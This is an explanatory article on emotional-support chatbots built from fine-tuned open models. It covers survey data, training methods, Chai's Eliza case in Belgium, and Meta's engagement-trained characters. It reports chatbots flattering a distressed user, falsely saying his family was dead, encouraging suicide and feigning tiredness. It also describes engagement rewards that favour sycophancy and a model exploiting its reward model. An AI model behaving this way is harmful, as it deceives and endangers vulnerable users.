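# Emotional-support chatbots built on fine-tuned open models: user well-being, harm prevention and accountability

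## What an emotional-support chatbot built on an open model is

An emotional-support chatbot is a conversational program that people use for comfort, companionship or help with distress, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a passage. Some companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT. Others publish the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, so anyone can download, run and alter them, subject only to any licence terms. A developer can then fine-tune one of these open-weight models, training it further on a smaller set of examples until it answers like a friend or counsellor.

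The products come in three common forms. Companion characters are invented personalities with a name and a history. Robb, presenting research by the US nonprofit Common Sense Media, ranks Character.AI as the most popular companion platform among teenagers. Its users create characters or talk to fictional personas, celebrities and anime figures. Wellness apps such as Wysa offer exercises for stress, low mood or poor sleep within a conversation. Therapy tools target the symptoms of a condition such as depression, and their makers may test them in clinical trials.

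These forms describe what a company offers, but people may use the product differently. For example, someone may confide a bereavement to a cartoon character. In *The Digital Mirror*, a review of generative AI in mental health care, Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues (2026) class fully automated chatbots as self-help tools and reserve the word "psychotherapy" for treatment by a licensed clinician who keeps clinical responsibility. They advise makers to avoid or define labels such as "AI therapist" because these invite misplaced trust.

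### Who uses them

Surveys cover chatbots in general, and few respondents could say which model an app runs on. The figures therefore measure overall chatbot use, not use of chatbots built on open models.

In November 2026 the polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's published a study of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, as Gault reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Most gave the companionship a middling rating. The study surveyed 15,925 people between May and August, using nonprobability online samples in 14 of the 16 countries, according to a FingerLakes1.com staff report, *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026). Respondents in those 14 countries were not chosen at random, and people who answer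 online surveys may well use AI more than others, so 33% is a rough estimate.

Survey estimates of chatbot use depend heavily on how the question is worded. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) used a broad definition of a companion, which, according to Robb, included chatting about one's day and role-play with characters from shows and games. *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew Research Center report by McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), found that 12% of US teenagers had got emotional support from chatbots. In England, Sandle reports that nearly 3% of the adolescents in one survey had turned to chatbots for mental health support. A teenager who only banters with a game character would count in the first figure but not the other two. Among adults, Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026)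 found that 27% of US internet users had significant emotional or social ties of some kind to AI.

The most detailed source on younger children is Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or roughly a third of all the children. Only 5% did so daily. ChatGPT, a closed product, was the most-used AI tool for 40%, followed by Google's tools at 24%.

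Gallup found that people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. In Common Sense Media's American survey, 54% of children who used AI every day felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. These figures cover every kind of AI use, including homework and search summaries, so they are weak evidence about companionship. A more relevant finding is that 45% of the lonelier AI users had discussed feelings with AI, compared with 31% of the rest.

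None of this shows whether chatbot use causes loneliness. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, time with a chatbot may displace time with friends, or something else may cause both loneliness and chatbot use. The FingerLakes1.com report notes that money, safety at home and the bond with a caregiver had the strongest associations with how young people rated their lives, and any of these could leave a teenager both lonelier and more often online. A survey that questions each person once would find the same percentages in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to follow the same people over time, as some have done with users of companion apps, or randomly assign who uses a chatbot.

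### How developers make one

Developers start by downloading an open model. Those on a small budget often choose one with about seven billion weights, because it fits on a single graphics processor. They usually take a version that the original developer (the organisation that trained and released the model) has already trained to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The tendency to refuse such requests is stored in the weights, so later training can weaken it.

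Next the developer needs examples of supportive talk. *MentalChat16K* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides a public set of about 16,000 question-and-answer pairs. Of these, 6,338 are based on real conversations from a clinical trial in which behavioural health coaches gave problem-solving therapy to people caring for a relative or friend in hospice or palliative care. Human transcribers typed up 378 recorded sessions, and the researchers used Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to condense each page of transcript into a single exchange. They dropped very short exchanges and removed names and other identifying details by hand. The other 9,775 pairs are synthetic. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, wrote both the patients' questions and the answers, across 33 topics in the proportions seen on an online counselling platform.

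A dataset like this reflects how it was made. Of the 421 caregivers who gave demographic information, 415 were women, and most of those were white. They were under strain, but the trial recruited them as carers, not as psychiatric patients. A commercial model imitating a counsellor wrote more than half the material. Each example is one question with one long answer, typically 200 to 400 words, so the dataset doesn't show how to respond to someone who comes back every night for six months.

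In an invented pair in the same format, the input is "Mum is in hospice and I snap at my brother every evening. I feel like a terrible person." The target reply is "Caring for a dying parent wears anyone down, and losing your temper doesn't make you a terrible person. What tends to happen just before you snap?"

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce such replies. The program feeds it the input *x* and makes it predict the target reply *y* one token, or word fragment, at a time. The quantity to reduce is the loss

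L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which is large when the model gave low probability to the token that actually came next. After each batch of examples the program nudges the weights so as to lower L. Over thousands of pairs, phrases of acknowledgement followed by a gentle question become likelier. The loss measures only resemblance to the example. Whether the reply is true, or would have helped the person who wrote in, does not enter into it.

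Adjusting all seven billion weights takes a lot of memory, so most small developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, so the model computes with W + BA. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the developer trains only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Although the added weights are few, they affect every reply. Xu and colleagues used a variant, QLoRA, which also compresses the fixed weights to four bits each. Seven billion weights then take up about 3.5 gigabytes instead of the 14 needed at the usual sixteen bits, and all the training ran on one processor.

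To test the training, Xu and colleagues gave the models 200 questions from Reddit and a mental health forum. GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini Pro scored the answers on seven qualities, including empathy, safety and respect for boundaries, and four people ranked the answers to 50 of the questions. The fine-tuned models did better than existing ones, and the human rankings agreed with the machine scores. This is decent evidence that the replies read better but weak evidence about care, because the human judges were a postdoctoral researcher and three master's students with training in computer and medical sciences, and nobody in distress talked to the models. One of the two automatic judges also came from the company whose model had written the synthetic examples, which could have raised the scores if both models favor similar phrasing.

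Many projects stop there, but others add a reward model, a second model that scores replies. Developers typically show people two answers to the same message, record which they prefer, and train the reward model to predict the choice. They can then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies, or have it draft several and send the one that scores best. The chatbot's replies therefore depend partly on what the score measures. A panel of clinicians will favour different replies from users tapping a thumbs-up, and users may favour sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of truth or their own interest. A company can also reward engagement, which measures how many people use the chatbot, how often and for how long, but not whether it does them good.

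The remaining layers are separate from the model's weights. A system prompt is a standing instruction given to the model before the user's words; Xu and colleagues instructed theirs to be "a helpful and empathetic mental health counseling assistant". A guard model is a separate classifier that checks messages or replies and flags or blocks unsafe ones. It may trigger a crisis protocol, the steps a service takes when a user shows signs of suicide or self-harm risk, such as displaying a helpline or alerting staff. The app supplies the rest, including the memory of earlier chats and the age check. Someone who copies only the fine-tuned weights gets the model's supportive conversational style but none of these protections.

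### Why open weights, and at what price

Cost is the most obvious reason to build on an open model. The weights are usually free, a modest machine can run them, and there is no closed provider charging for every message. Control matters as much to a company whose product is a personality. The provider of a closed model may update it and change how a companion talks overnight, retire the model, or close the company's account. A company that stores an open model's weights itself can keep running the same model.

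Privacy is another reason to build on an open model, as MentalChat16K illustrates. Xu and colleagues thought ChatGPT would be ideal for tidying the transcripts, but they could not upload patients' words to a commercial platform, so they ran Mistral locally. A support app's operator can likewise tell users that running its own copy of a model keeps their conversations from the company that made it, but the operator can still store them. Wang, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, warn that mishandling such data can cause distress and stigma.

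In exchange, the developer takes over work that a closed provider would otherwise share. No outside company screens the traffic, cuts off a reckless developer, or tests whether the fine-tuned model still refuses what the original refused. This is measured by the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful requests in a test that a model answers instead of refusing, and a figure published for the original model may not hold after fine-tuning. The developer is also responsible for security, crisis procedures and repairs, which are much harder for a two-person company to afford than the download.

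### From original developer to user

At least four parties are involved. The original developer trains and releases the model, and generally cannot see how others change or use it after downloading it. The dataset maker decides what good support looks like in the training examples, often without knowing who will train on them. The deployer, the person or company that adapts the model and offers it to users, chooses the character, the guard model and the crisis protocol, and is normally the only party able to see when conversations go wrong. The user sees only the finished app, with its friendly name.

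Suppose a start-up fine-tunes a Mistral model on MentalChat16K. Mistral AI made the weights, OpenAI's model generated more than half the examples, the others are based on the caregivers' sessions, and a university group assembled the dataset. If the chatbot then gives a grieving man bad advice, the flaw might have come from the base model, a synthetic answer, a careless system prompt or the lack of a guard model. Without records from each stage, it may be impossible to tell which. The law divides duties among these parties differently from place to place. In practice, the deployer can still change the product, but the original developer often cannot recall the model.

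### What makes a user vulnerable

The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Only 35% of the children in the Common Sense Media survey knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones.

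A soothing reply can affect someone with a mental illness differently. Cavalera and colleagues describe how a therapist sometimes declines to mirror a patient and offers a "calibrated mismatch", a different reading of events that loosens a rigid belief. A chatbot that tends to agree may instead confirm a delusion or a harsh view of oneself. The people most at risk may also have the fewest alternatives, since Wang and colleagues cite estimates that 76% to 85% of people with mental disorders receive no effective treatment. In the same review, 16 of the 20 studies of therapeutic chatbots and similar tools addressed the general population, and only five addressed a vulnerable or underserved group.

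Isolation removes the people who might notice a problem and raises the odds of emotional dependence, a reliance on the chatbot that the user finds hard to reduce and that crowds out other support. Most children surveyed by Common Sense Media would take their feelings to a person first, and only 5% would go to a chatbot first. Among the least happy, who rated their lives at six or below out of ten, 16% would go to a chatbot first. Sandle reports that in England, too, use of chatbots for mental health support was markedly higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people. An acute crisis can affect even an adult with no diagnosis and plenty of friends. For a few hours, that person may be at risk of suicide or self-harm and less able to judge advice. A chatbot can bring in a human only if the deployer has built a way to do it.

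Confiding in a chatbot makes even someone who is well more vulnerable, because they have given its operator sensitive data and begun to trust the chatbot. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes a survey by the Christian youth organisation Young Life, in which most young people with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. A quarter of the American children who had discussed feelings with AI sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do. Yet 61% of the children who had done so told Common Sense Media that no chatbot had ever given them information about where to find mental health support.

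## Chai's Eliza and a death in Belgium, 2023

On 28 March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot called Eliza. *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) draws on a long interview with his widow and on the chats saved on his phone and computer. It uses the pseudonyms Pierre and Claire for the couple. Eliza was a character on Chai, a companion app whose makers had fine-tuned an open-weight model.

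### What the logs showed and what Claire believed

Pierre was a health researcher with two young children. According to Claire, he became anxious about the climate about two years before the interview. He had begun a doctorate, but set it aside after a disappointing publication. He read about global warming obsessively, withdrew from his family, became very religious and came to see technology, especially artificial intelligence, as the only solution. A year before his death, and well before he found the app, Claire pressed him to go to a hospital emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit him or prescribe treatment.

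Claire said that after he found Eliza, he typed more and more, and the chatbot became a confidant he could not do without. Her account would fit emotional dependence, but it is a grieving relative's description. Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven* reported that she discovered the chat history only after he died.

The conversations, which La Libre's journalists read, began with overpopulation and the limits of economic growth. Eliza's replies flattered Pierre, almost always went along with his reasoning and never contradicted him. Later replies became romantic and religious, and one falsely stated that his wife and children were dead. Pierre raised the idea of giving up his life if Eliza would look after the planet. In *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal* (Lovens, 2023), Mieke De Ketelaere, an AI specialist who helped the family reach the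 newspaper, pointed out that the chat simply carried on after the word "suicide" came up.

Claire is convinced that her husband would be alive without Eliza, and a psychiatrist he saw occasionally felt the same. Both knew him, so their judgement deserves weight, but neither could know how those six weeks would have gone without the app. His anxiety, his isolation and the earlier crisis all predated it. The press accounts do not establish whether he had a diagnosis, was psychotic or took medication, and La Libre printed only a small part of the chats. The conversations may have deepened his distress, replaced help he would otherwise have sought, or accompanied a decline already under way, and more than one of these could be true. The criticism of the product holds in any of these cases, because a man disclosed suicidal thoughts to a commercial service and it did not respond with any crisis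 protocol.

### GPT-J as a companion

Some early coverage blamed the wrong model. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) names OpenAI's product in its headline, though the article correctly identifies the model as GPT-J. EleutherAI, a group of open-source AI researchers, released this six-billion-parameter model in 2021. EleutherAI had trained it only to continue text, without the refusal training that later open models usually have, so any protection for users had to come from the deployer.

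The deployer, Chai Research of Palo Alto, California, had only a handful of employees, according to De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023). It gave users 70 free messages a day and pressed them to subscribe for 14 euros a month. Chai did not market the app for mental health, according to Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023). Users picked characters such as a goth friend or a rockstar boyfriend, or created their own by writing a first message, facts to remember and a prompt. Eliza was the default character, but Vice also found several user-made Elizas with different personalities, so the name does not identify which one Pierre talked to.

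De Ketelaere suspected that people were amusing themselves at Pierre's expense through the bot, because some of its replies contained exclamations and complaints about work. This was conjecture, and she had found that the platform's rules barred developers from typing replies live. A simpler explanation is that Chai's engineers had fine-tuned GPT-J on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversation data had made its replies bland. A model trained on fiction will readily produce a weary or jealous character without anyone typing its replies.

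Chai's co-founders accepted that this behaviour was their doing. One of them, Thomas Rialan, told Vice that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's model, since "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's work. Deployers rarely state so clearly who did what. Mathieu Michel, then Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, met the family, called for clearly defined responsibilities and set up a working group to study the European Union's draft AI Act.

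### Tests before and after the crisis message

Before Chai changed anything, a De Standaard journalist created a character on the app and posed as a depressed person. The bot tried a few times to cheer the journalist up, then produced replies that encouraged suicide. Neither this conversation nor earlier ones on the subject triggered an alarm or a referral to a helpline. The app did have a filter for sexually explicit content, which users could turn off.

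The newspaper sent Rialan a screenshot. He replied that the bots were meant to be friends, that the company had never intended harm, and that a very small team was working hard on safety. A few days later he sent evidence that the app had started showing a warning on the Monday before La Libre's story appeared on Tuesday. The Markup's *In AI We (Don’t) Trust* quotes the warning: "If you have suicidal thoughts, do not hesitate to seek help."

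William Beauchamp, the other co-founder, told Vice that the team had worked around the clock to add the feature. He compared it to the notices that Twitter and Instagram place under worrying posts. But when Vice's reporters tried the updated app, it still gave dangerous information about suicide when they explicitly asked for it. The notice appeared beneath the conversation and did not change the model's weights. To stop such replies, Chai would have had to retrain the model or put a guard model between it and the user.

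Both newsrooms ran only a few conversations, and De Standaard tested a character it had created, not Eliza. Their tests prove that the app could produce such replies before and after the change, but measuring how often it complied with harmful requests would have taken hundreds of them.

### How Chai picked its replies

In the same month, Chai's researchers published a paper on how to keep users talking, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). It treated engagement as the property to optimise in a social chatbot. The researchers did not measure anyone's mood or safety, and their results cannot explain Pierre's death. It is also not known whether their method chose any of the replies he received, because Chai dates the method's general launch to March 2023, earlier trials reached only some users, and La Libre withheld the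 date of his death.

Irvine and colleagues based their labels on users' behavior rather than asking people to compare replies. They collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the bot, along with what happened next. The simplest scheme gave a reply the label y = 1 if the user sent at least K more messages and y = 0 otherwise. K = 2 worked best. A second scheme gave 0 to any reply the user asked the app to regenerate, and a third used star ratings.

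The team then trained a reward model on these labels. They used versions of GPT-2, an older open-weight model from OpenAI, the smallest with 124 million weights. For a candidate reply r it estimates

R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, the conversation so far).

When a user sends a message, the fine-tuned GPT-J generates four replies, the reward model scores each one, and the app sends the reply with the highest score. Suppose someone types "I'm dreading work tomorrow" and the drafts include "Get some sleep, it may look better in the morning" and "What did your boss do this time?" If the reward model gives these two 0.55 and 0.80 (invented figures) and the other two score lower, the app sends the question. This selection does not change GPT-J's weights.

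To test this, the researchers randomly assigned users to the plain chatbot or the same chatbot with a reward model. In one experiment, a reward model trained on 12 million examples of whether the conversation continued lengthened the average conversation by 51%. The paper's headline figure is a gain of up to 70%. A separate trial followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days to measure retention, the share of users still active on day 30. All gains are measured against the plain chatbot.

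| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 100 out of 1,000 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% gain raises that to 130. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so the second and third reward models are hard to tell apart, but both clearly beat the first. The reward model that prolonged conversations most raised retention least, which suggests that users don't always like long conversations. Parts of the manuscript are unfinished, with an "X" where some results should be.

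The labels don't record why a user stops or continues. A reply gets a 0 whether the user logs off because it was dull or because they feel better and are going to bed. A user who keeps typing out of desperation produces the same 1s as one who is enjoying a story. This follows from using continuation as the measure of quality, whether or not anyone at Chai intended it.

The averages also excluded the heaviest use. On 25 October 2022 the app hosted 531,044 conversations. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2%, or about 6,400, had more than 500. Because a few enormous conversations would make the mean unstable, Irvine and colleagues counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This is a reasonable statistical choice, but it leaves out the users one would look at first for signs of dependence.

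Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, compared with 5 for a tenfold larger reward model. A company with millions of users therefore has an advantage that open weights alone can't provide. Irvine and colleagues planned to keep retraining both models on new conversations.

### The ELIZA effect and the argument from deception

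Chai's default character shares its name with ELIZA, the first famous chatbot, which MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. The program looked for a keyword in what the user typed and turned it into a simple phrase or question. If a user mentioned a quarrel with their mother, it might ask to hear more about the family. If it found no keyword, it used stock lines such as "please go on". Weizenbaum had it imitate a psychotherapist because reflecting a person's words back requires no knowledge of the world. According to 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*, people told the program very intimate things.

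This unsettled Weizenbaum, who had never meant ELIZA as therapy. His friend Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist, saw an opportunity in it. According to 99% Invisible, Colby had worked in a large state hospital where patients were lucky to see a therapist once a month. The term "ELIZA effect" now refers to the tendency to attribute understanding, feelings or a self to a program because of how it converses.

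Critics of companion apps often argue that the apps deceive their users. De Ketelaere told Lovens that Eliza's claim to remember an earlier discussion was a lie, and that such bots say they are tired or have had a busy day to seem human. The program has no intentions, so the accusation applies to whoever built it to talk that way. Her memory example is weaker, because an app can feed earlier messages or saved facts back to the model, but the claims about tiredness and busy days are false. Vice noted that the makers of ChatGPT and Google's Bard trained their chatbots not to present themselves as emotional beings.

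The obvious reply is that users know they are talking to a chatbot. Pierre knew, because he had told his wife that Eliza was a chatbot from an American start-up. Chai's characters are openly fictional, and people do not consider a novelist to be lying when a character declares love.

That answers the charge that Eliza passed for a human being, but a person can know that a chatbot is a machine and still be wrong about what information it has or what it can do. Pierre had placed his hopes in artificial intelligence before he met Eliza, so labelling it as an AI might have raised his trust in it. The comparison with novels also fails, because a novel does not respond to its reader or contain claims about the reader's real wife and children. It is therefore fair to call particular false statements deceptive, and a deployer can train or filter them out. But deception does not explain the attachment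 itself, since people confided in Weizenbaum's program even though it made almost no claims about itself.

### Chai by 2026

Chai kept training its models for engagement. According to its own timeline, it updated its main model in May 2023 to make users less likely to end a chat session, this time by changing the model's weights. In December 2025 it added models with 235 billion weights, and reported that screen time and revenue each rose by 25%. Chai (2026) put its own value at $1.4 billion in a press release.

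The fullest outside account of Chai's safeguards is *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. It covers July to September 2025 and relies on the companies' answers, which eSafety did not test. Chai reported the equivalent of 6.5 people working on safety, including contractors and engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on it. The company took no action against users it found to be under its minimum age, and 22% of its models had no tool for detecting self-harm in users' messages.

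eSafety also found that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages, which is what the 2023 notice was supposed to do. Chai's own description differs. It told the regulator that a separate model took over such conversations and offered "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". Without a test, the two accounts cannot be reconciled. By March 2026 Chai had stopped offering free access in Australia, and anyone there who wanted to chat had to pay.

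In July 2026 the app was going through Apple's App Store review. PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026), a company release, put Chai's annual revenue at more than $100 million and its staff at about 15. Beauchamp called the new version the safest yet, but the release contains no test results. He described a safety system that the whole team had finished during a twelve-hour Saturday at the office.

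## Meta's social characters and training for engagement

Chai was a small start-up when it published its method for keeping users talking. Three years later Meta, which owns Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, described a much larger effort with the same aim in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers 15 generations of models built between January 2024 and April 2025. Users invent the characters that the models play, giving each a name, traits and instructions. Meta built seven generations before opening the service to the public on 29 July 2024, and deployed eight more afterwards.

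Meta started from Llama 3.1, an open-weight model it had trained itself, and uses the adapted models in its own products. As both the original developer and the deployer, it can analyse the conversations, change the weights and replace a bad version. EleutherAI had no such control over what Chai did with GPT-J. Outsiders can try the published method on the base model, but they can study the characters only through Meta's apps.

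Nie and colleagues explicitly aim to increase engagement. Because nobody can calculate how a small change to the chatbot's weights would affect the number of messages people send, the team trains reward models to estimate which replies people will find engaging. It then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly, tests it on users and repeats the process.

### From conversations to rankings

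Each cycle begins with users' conversations with the current version. Automatic filters remove unsafe material and identifying details. Another program discards near-duplicates, and the team then adjusts the mix. At least 10% of the samples are opening exchanges, because first impressions matter. No character may supply more than 3%. The team also keeps some long conversations, partly for what it calls "power user retention".

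Paid annotators then read a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and choose the more engaging reply. Some work from saved conversations, and others chat with the character themselves. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and sometimes rewrite a poor reply. Annotators can judge which reply is more engaging, but they can't know how a user felt the next day.

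The choices train a reward model, which itself starts from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. It gives each reply y a score r(x, y), where x stands for the character's instructions and the conversation so far. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the difference between two scores into a probability that people will prefer the first reply:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

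The quantity to reduce in training is the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose someone tells a pirate character, "My exam went badly." Reply A is "Sit down, shipmate. Which question sank you?" and reply B is "I am sorry to hear that." The annotator chooses A. If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4 (invented figures), the difference of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% chance that A is preferred, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 31% and the loss would be 1.17. Training raises A's score relative to B's. Once the difference reaches 2, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

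The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as any other pair 0.8 apart. Scores therefore have no fixed zero, and comparing scores from different conversations is not very informative. Nie and colleagues encountered this problem when they looked for conversations that the chatbot handled badly. Long conversations tended to score low regardless of quality, so picking the conversations with the lowest average scores gave them four times too many role-play and romantic ones. They switched to conversations in which the candidate replies received widely differing scores.

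The last reward model tested agreed with the annotators' choices only 74.6% of the time on saved conversations and 65.0% on live chats. Guessing would score 50%.

### From scores to a new chatbot

The team trained a second group of models to estimate the chance that a user will continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumbs-up, or give negative feedback. Chai had used a similar continuation signal to choose which replies to send. Meta's team used only the predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up, and only to help select training examples. It did not use them as direct rewards because they were too easy to exploit. For example, users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and thanks are common, so a chatbot trained on that signal could learn sycophancy.

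In rejection sampling, a model writes several replies to the same message, the reward model scores them, and the program keeps the best one if its score passes a threshold. If the scores are 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.0 and the threshold is 1, the first reply becomes a training example and the program discards the others. Meta serves users a model with 70 billion weights, but it also trained versions with 405 billion weights to help write the replies used in this process.

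The team then runs supervised fine-tuning on the winning replies, mixed with safety examples and some of Llama's original training data. Next, it applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot using pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a reward model. The team treats this step as a small patch for urgent safety and style problems.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes a group of replies, the reward model scores them, and the program makes above-average replies more likely and below-average ones less likely. In the example above, the average is 0.5, so the first reply gets a push of +0.7 and the last one gets −0.5. This is the core of a method called GRPO, which also penalizes the chatbot for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. In one test, GRPO raised the number of people engaging by 1.52% more than the method it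 replaced.

During this stage, the program keeps the conversation so far fixed and improves only the next reply. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that methods for optimising whole conversations need more work. If a reply leads someone to log off and ring a friend, it gets no reward for what happens after the call.

### Results on users

Meta tested each new version for seven days, randomly assigning about 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one. It compared the two on breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days on which users engaged. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among users who engaged at least once. If active users of the old model send 50 messages a week, a 19.4% gain in depth brings that to about 60.

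| Version | Release | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | August 2024 | −0.38% | +3.52% |
| V9 | September 2024 | +1.73% | +1.38% |
| V10 | September 2024 | +2.09% | +3.8% |
| V11 | October 2024 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| V12 | November 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| V13 | January 2025 | +2.12% | +19.4% |
| V14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| V15 | March 2025 | +0.41% | +5.0% |

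Nie and colleagues summarise this as 7 of 8 models raising engagement. That is true of breadth and depth separately, but only six models improved on both, because V8 lost breadth and V12 lost depth. Only four (V10, V11, V13 and V14) gained more than the margin of error on both. The largest gains on the two measures, 8.8% and 19.4%, came from different versions. Some of the increase came from images, which users could request from V9 and which V10 could send unprompted.

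Depth can mislead because it leaves out anyone who stops using the product. If one user sends 10 messages a week and another sends 90, the average is 50. If the first user quits, depth rises to 90 although nobody is chatting more. Reporting breadth alongside depth guards against this, but a few heavy users can still raise the average.

On users' conversations, the reward model scored V12's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual range, yet real users engaged less deeply with V12. The chatbot had learned to produce what the reward model scored highly, including where the reward model was wrong. The team now recommends keeping this win rate below 65%, but that can only be a rule of thumb, since V14 reached 68.1% and brought the largest gain in engagement breadth. Meta caught the V12 problem because it measured engagement directly and could see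 that it had diverged from the reward model's scores. It had no equivalent check for whether engagement had diverged from well-being.

### What the safety section covers

According to the paper's safety section, the team adopted the safety standards of Llama 3.1 and aimed to reduce both unsafe replies and refusals of harmless requests. Classifiers check each character when a user creates it, and the system rejects any that breaks a required rule. The system also blocks unsafe messages and replies during conversations. Before release, each model must pass automatic tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output.

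Nie and colleagues name user well-being in their introduction as one of the themes of the conversations, but they report no data on it, including users' loneliness, mood, emotional dependence or time with other people. Their published results cover engagement, annotators' preferences, obedience to a character's instructions, refusals, tone, formatting and standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They report that false refusals in internal tests fell from 19.6% to 14.6% over the 15 versions, but they don't report how often the models complied with harmful requests.

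One of the tone measures could work against a vulnerable user. The team counted "preachy" replies as a fault, and the share of replies that were not preachy rose from 76.3% in V4 to 94.9% in V11. A moralising chatbot may drive away someone who needs help, but the language model that judged the replies might also class a suggestion to go to bed, or to tell a sister what is wrong, as preachy. The published definition, "overly moralizing or lecturing", leaves unclear whether such suggestions count.

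### Short relief and longer trials

A conversation with a companion chatbot can ease loneliness for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes on one activity, such as talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. The chatbot ran on a closed OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. Among the 54 people who talked to it, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8, an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25). Talking to a person had nearly the same effect (d = 0.24, 46 people), YouTube had no significant effect, and doing nothing made people lonelier. The researchers excluded 305 of their 601 recruits for failing comprehension checks, but the results held when they included those people. In another experiment, people used a chatbot daily for a week, and the relief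 recurred.

Over two weeks or more, the benefit is harder to find. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, they texted a randomly chosen student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, though students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it.

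The comparison may overstate the advantage of human partners. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, points out that students in the human-partner group had met briefly face to face, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier chats. Students also have plenty of company nearby, and Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, thought a chatbot might do more for isolated older people. There is too little evidence on older people to tell. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials with 190 participants, some of which may have used robots, and its estimate ranges from a very large fall in loneliness to a large rise.

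In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either using Replika, a commercial companion, or playing word games. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health. People who wanted company more tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and people who saw it that way reported larger effects, positive or negative, on their relationships.

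In the best-known trial, MIT and OpenAI's *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence or problematic use. OpenAI wrote in its summary that non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, but the paper's main result does not support this.

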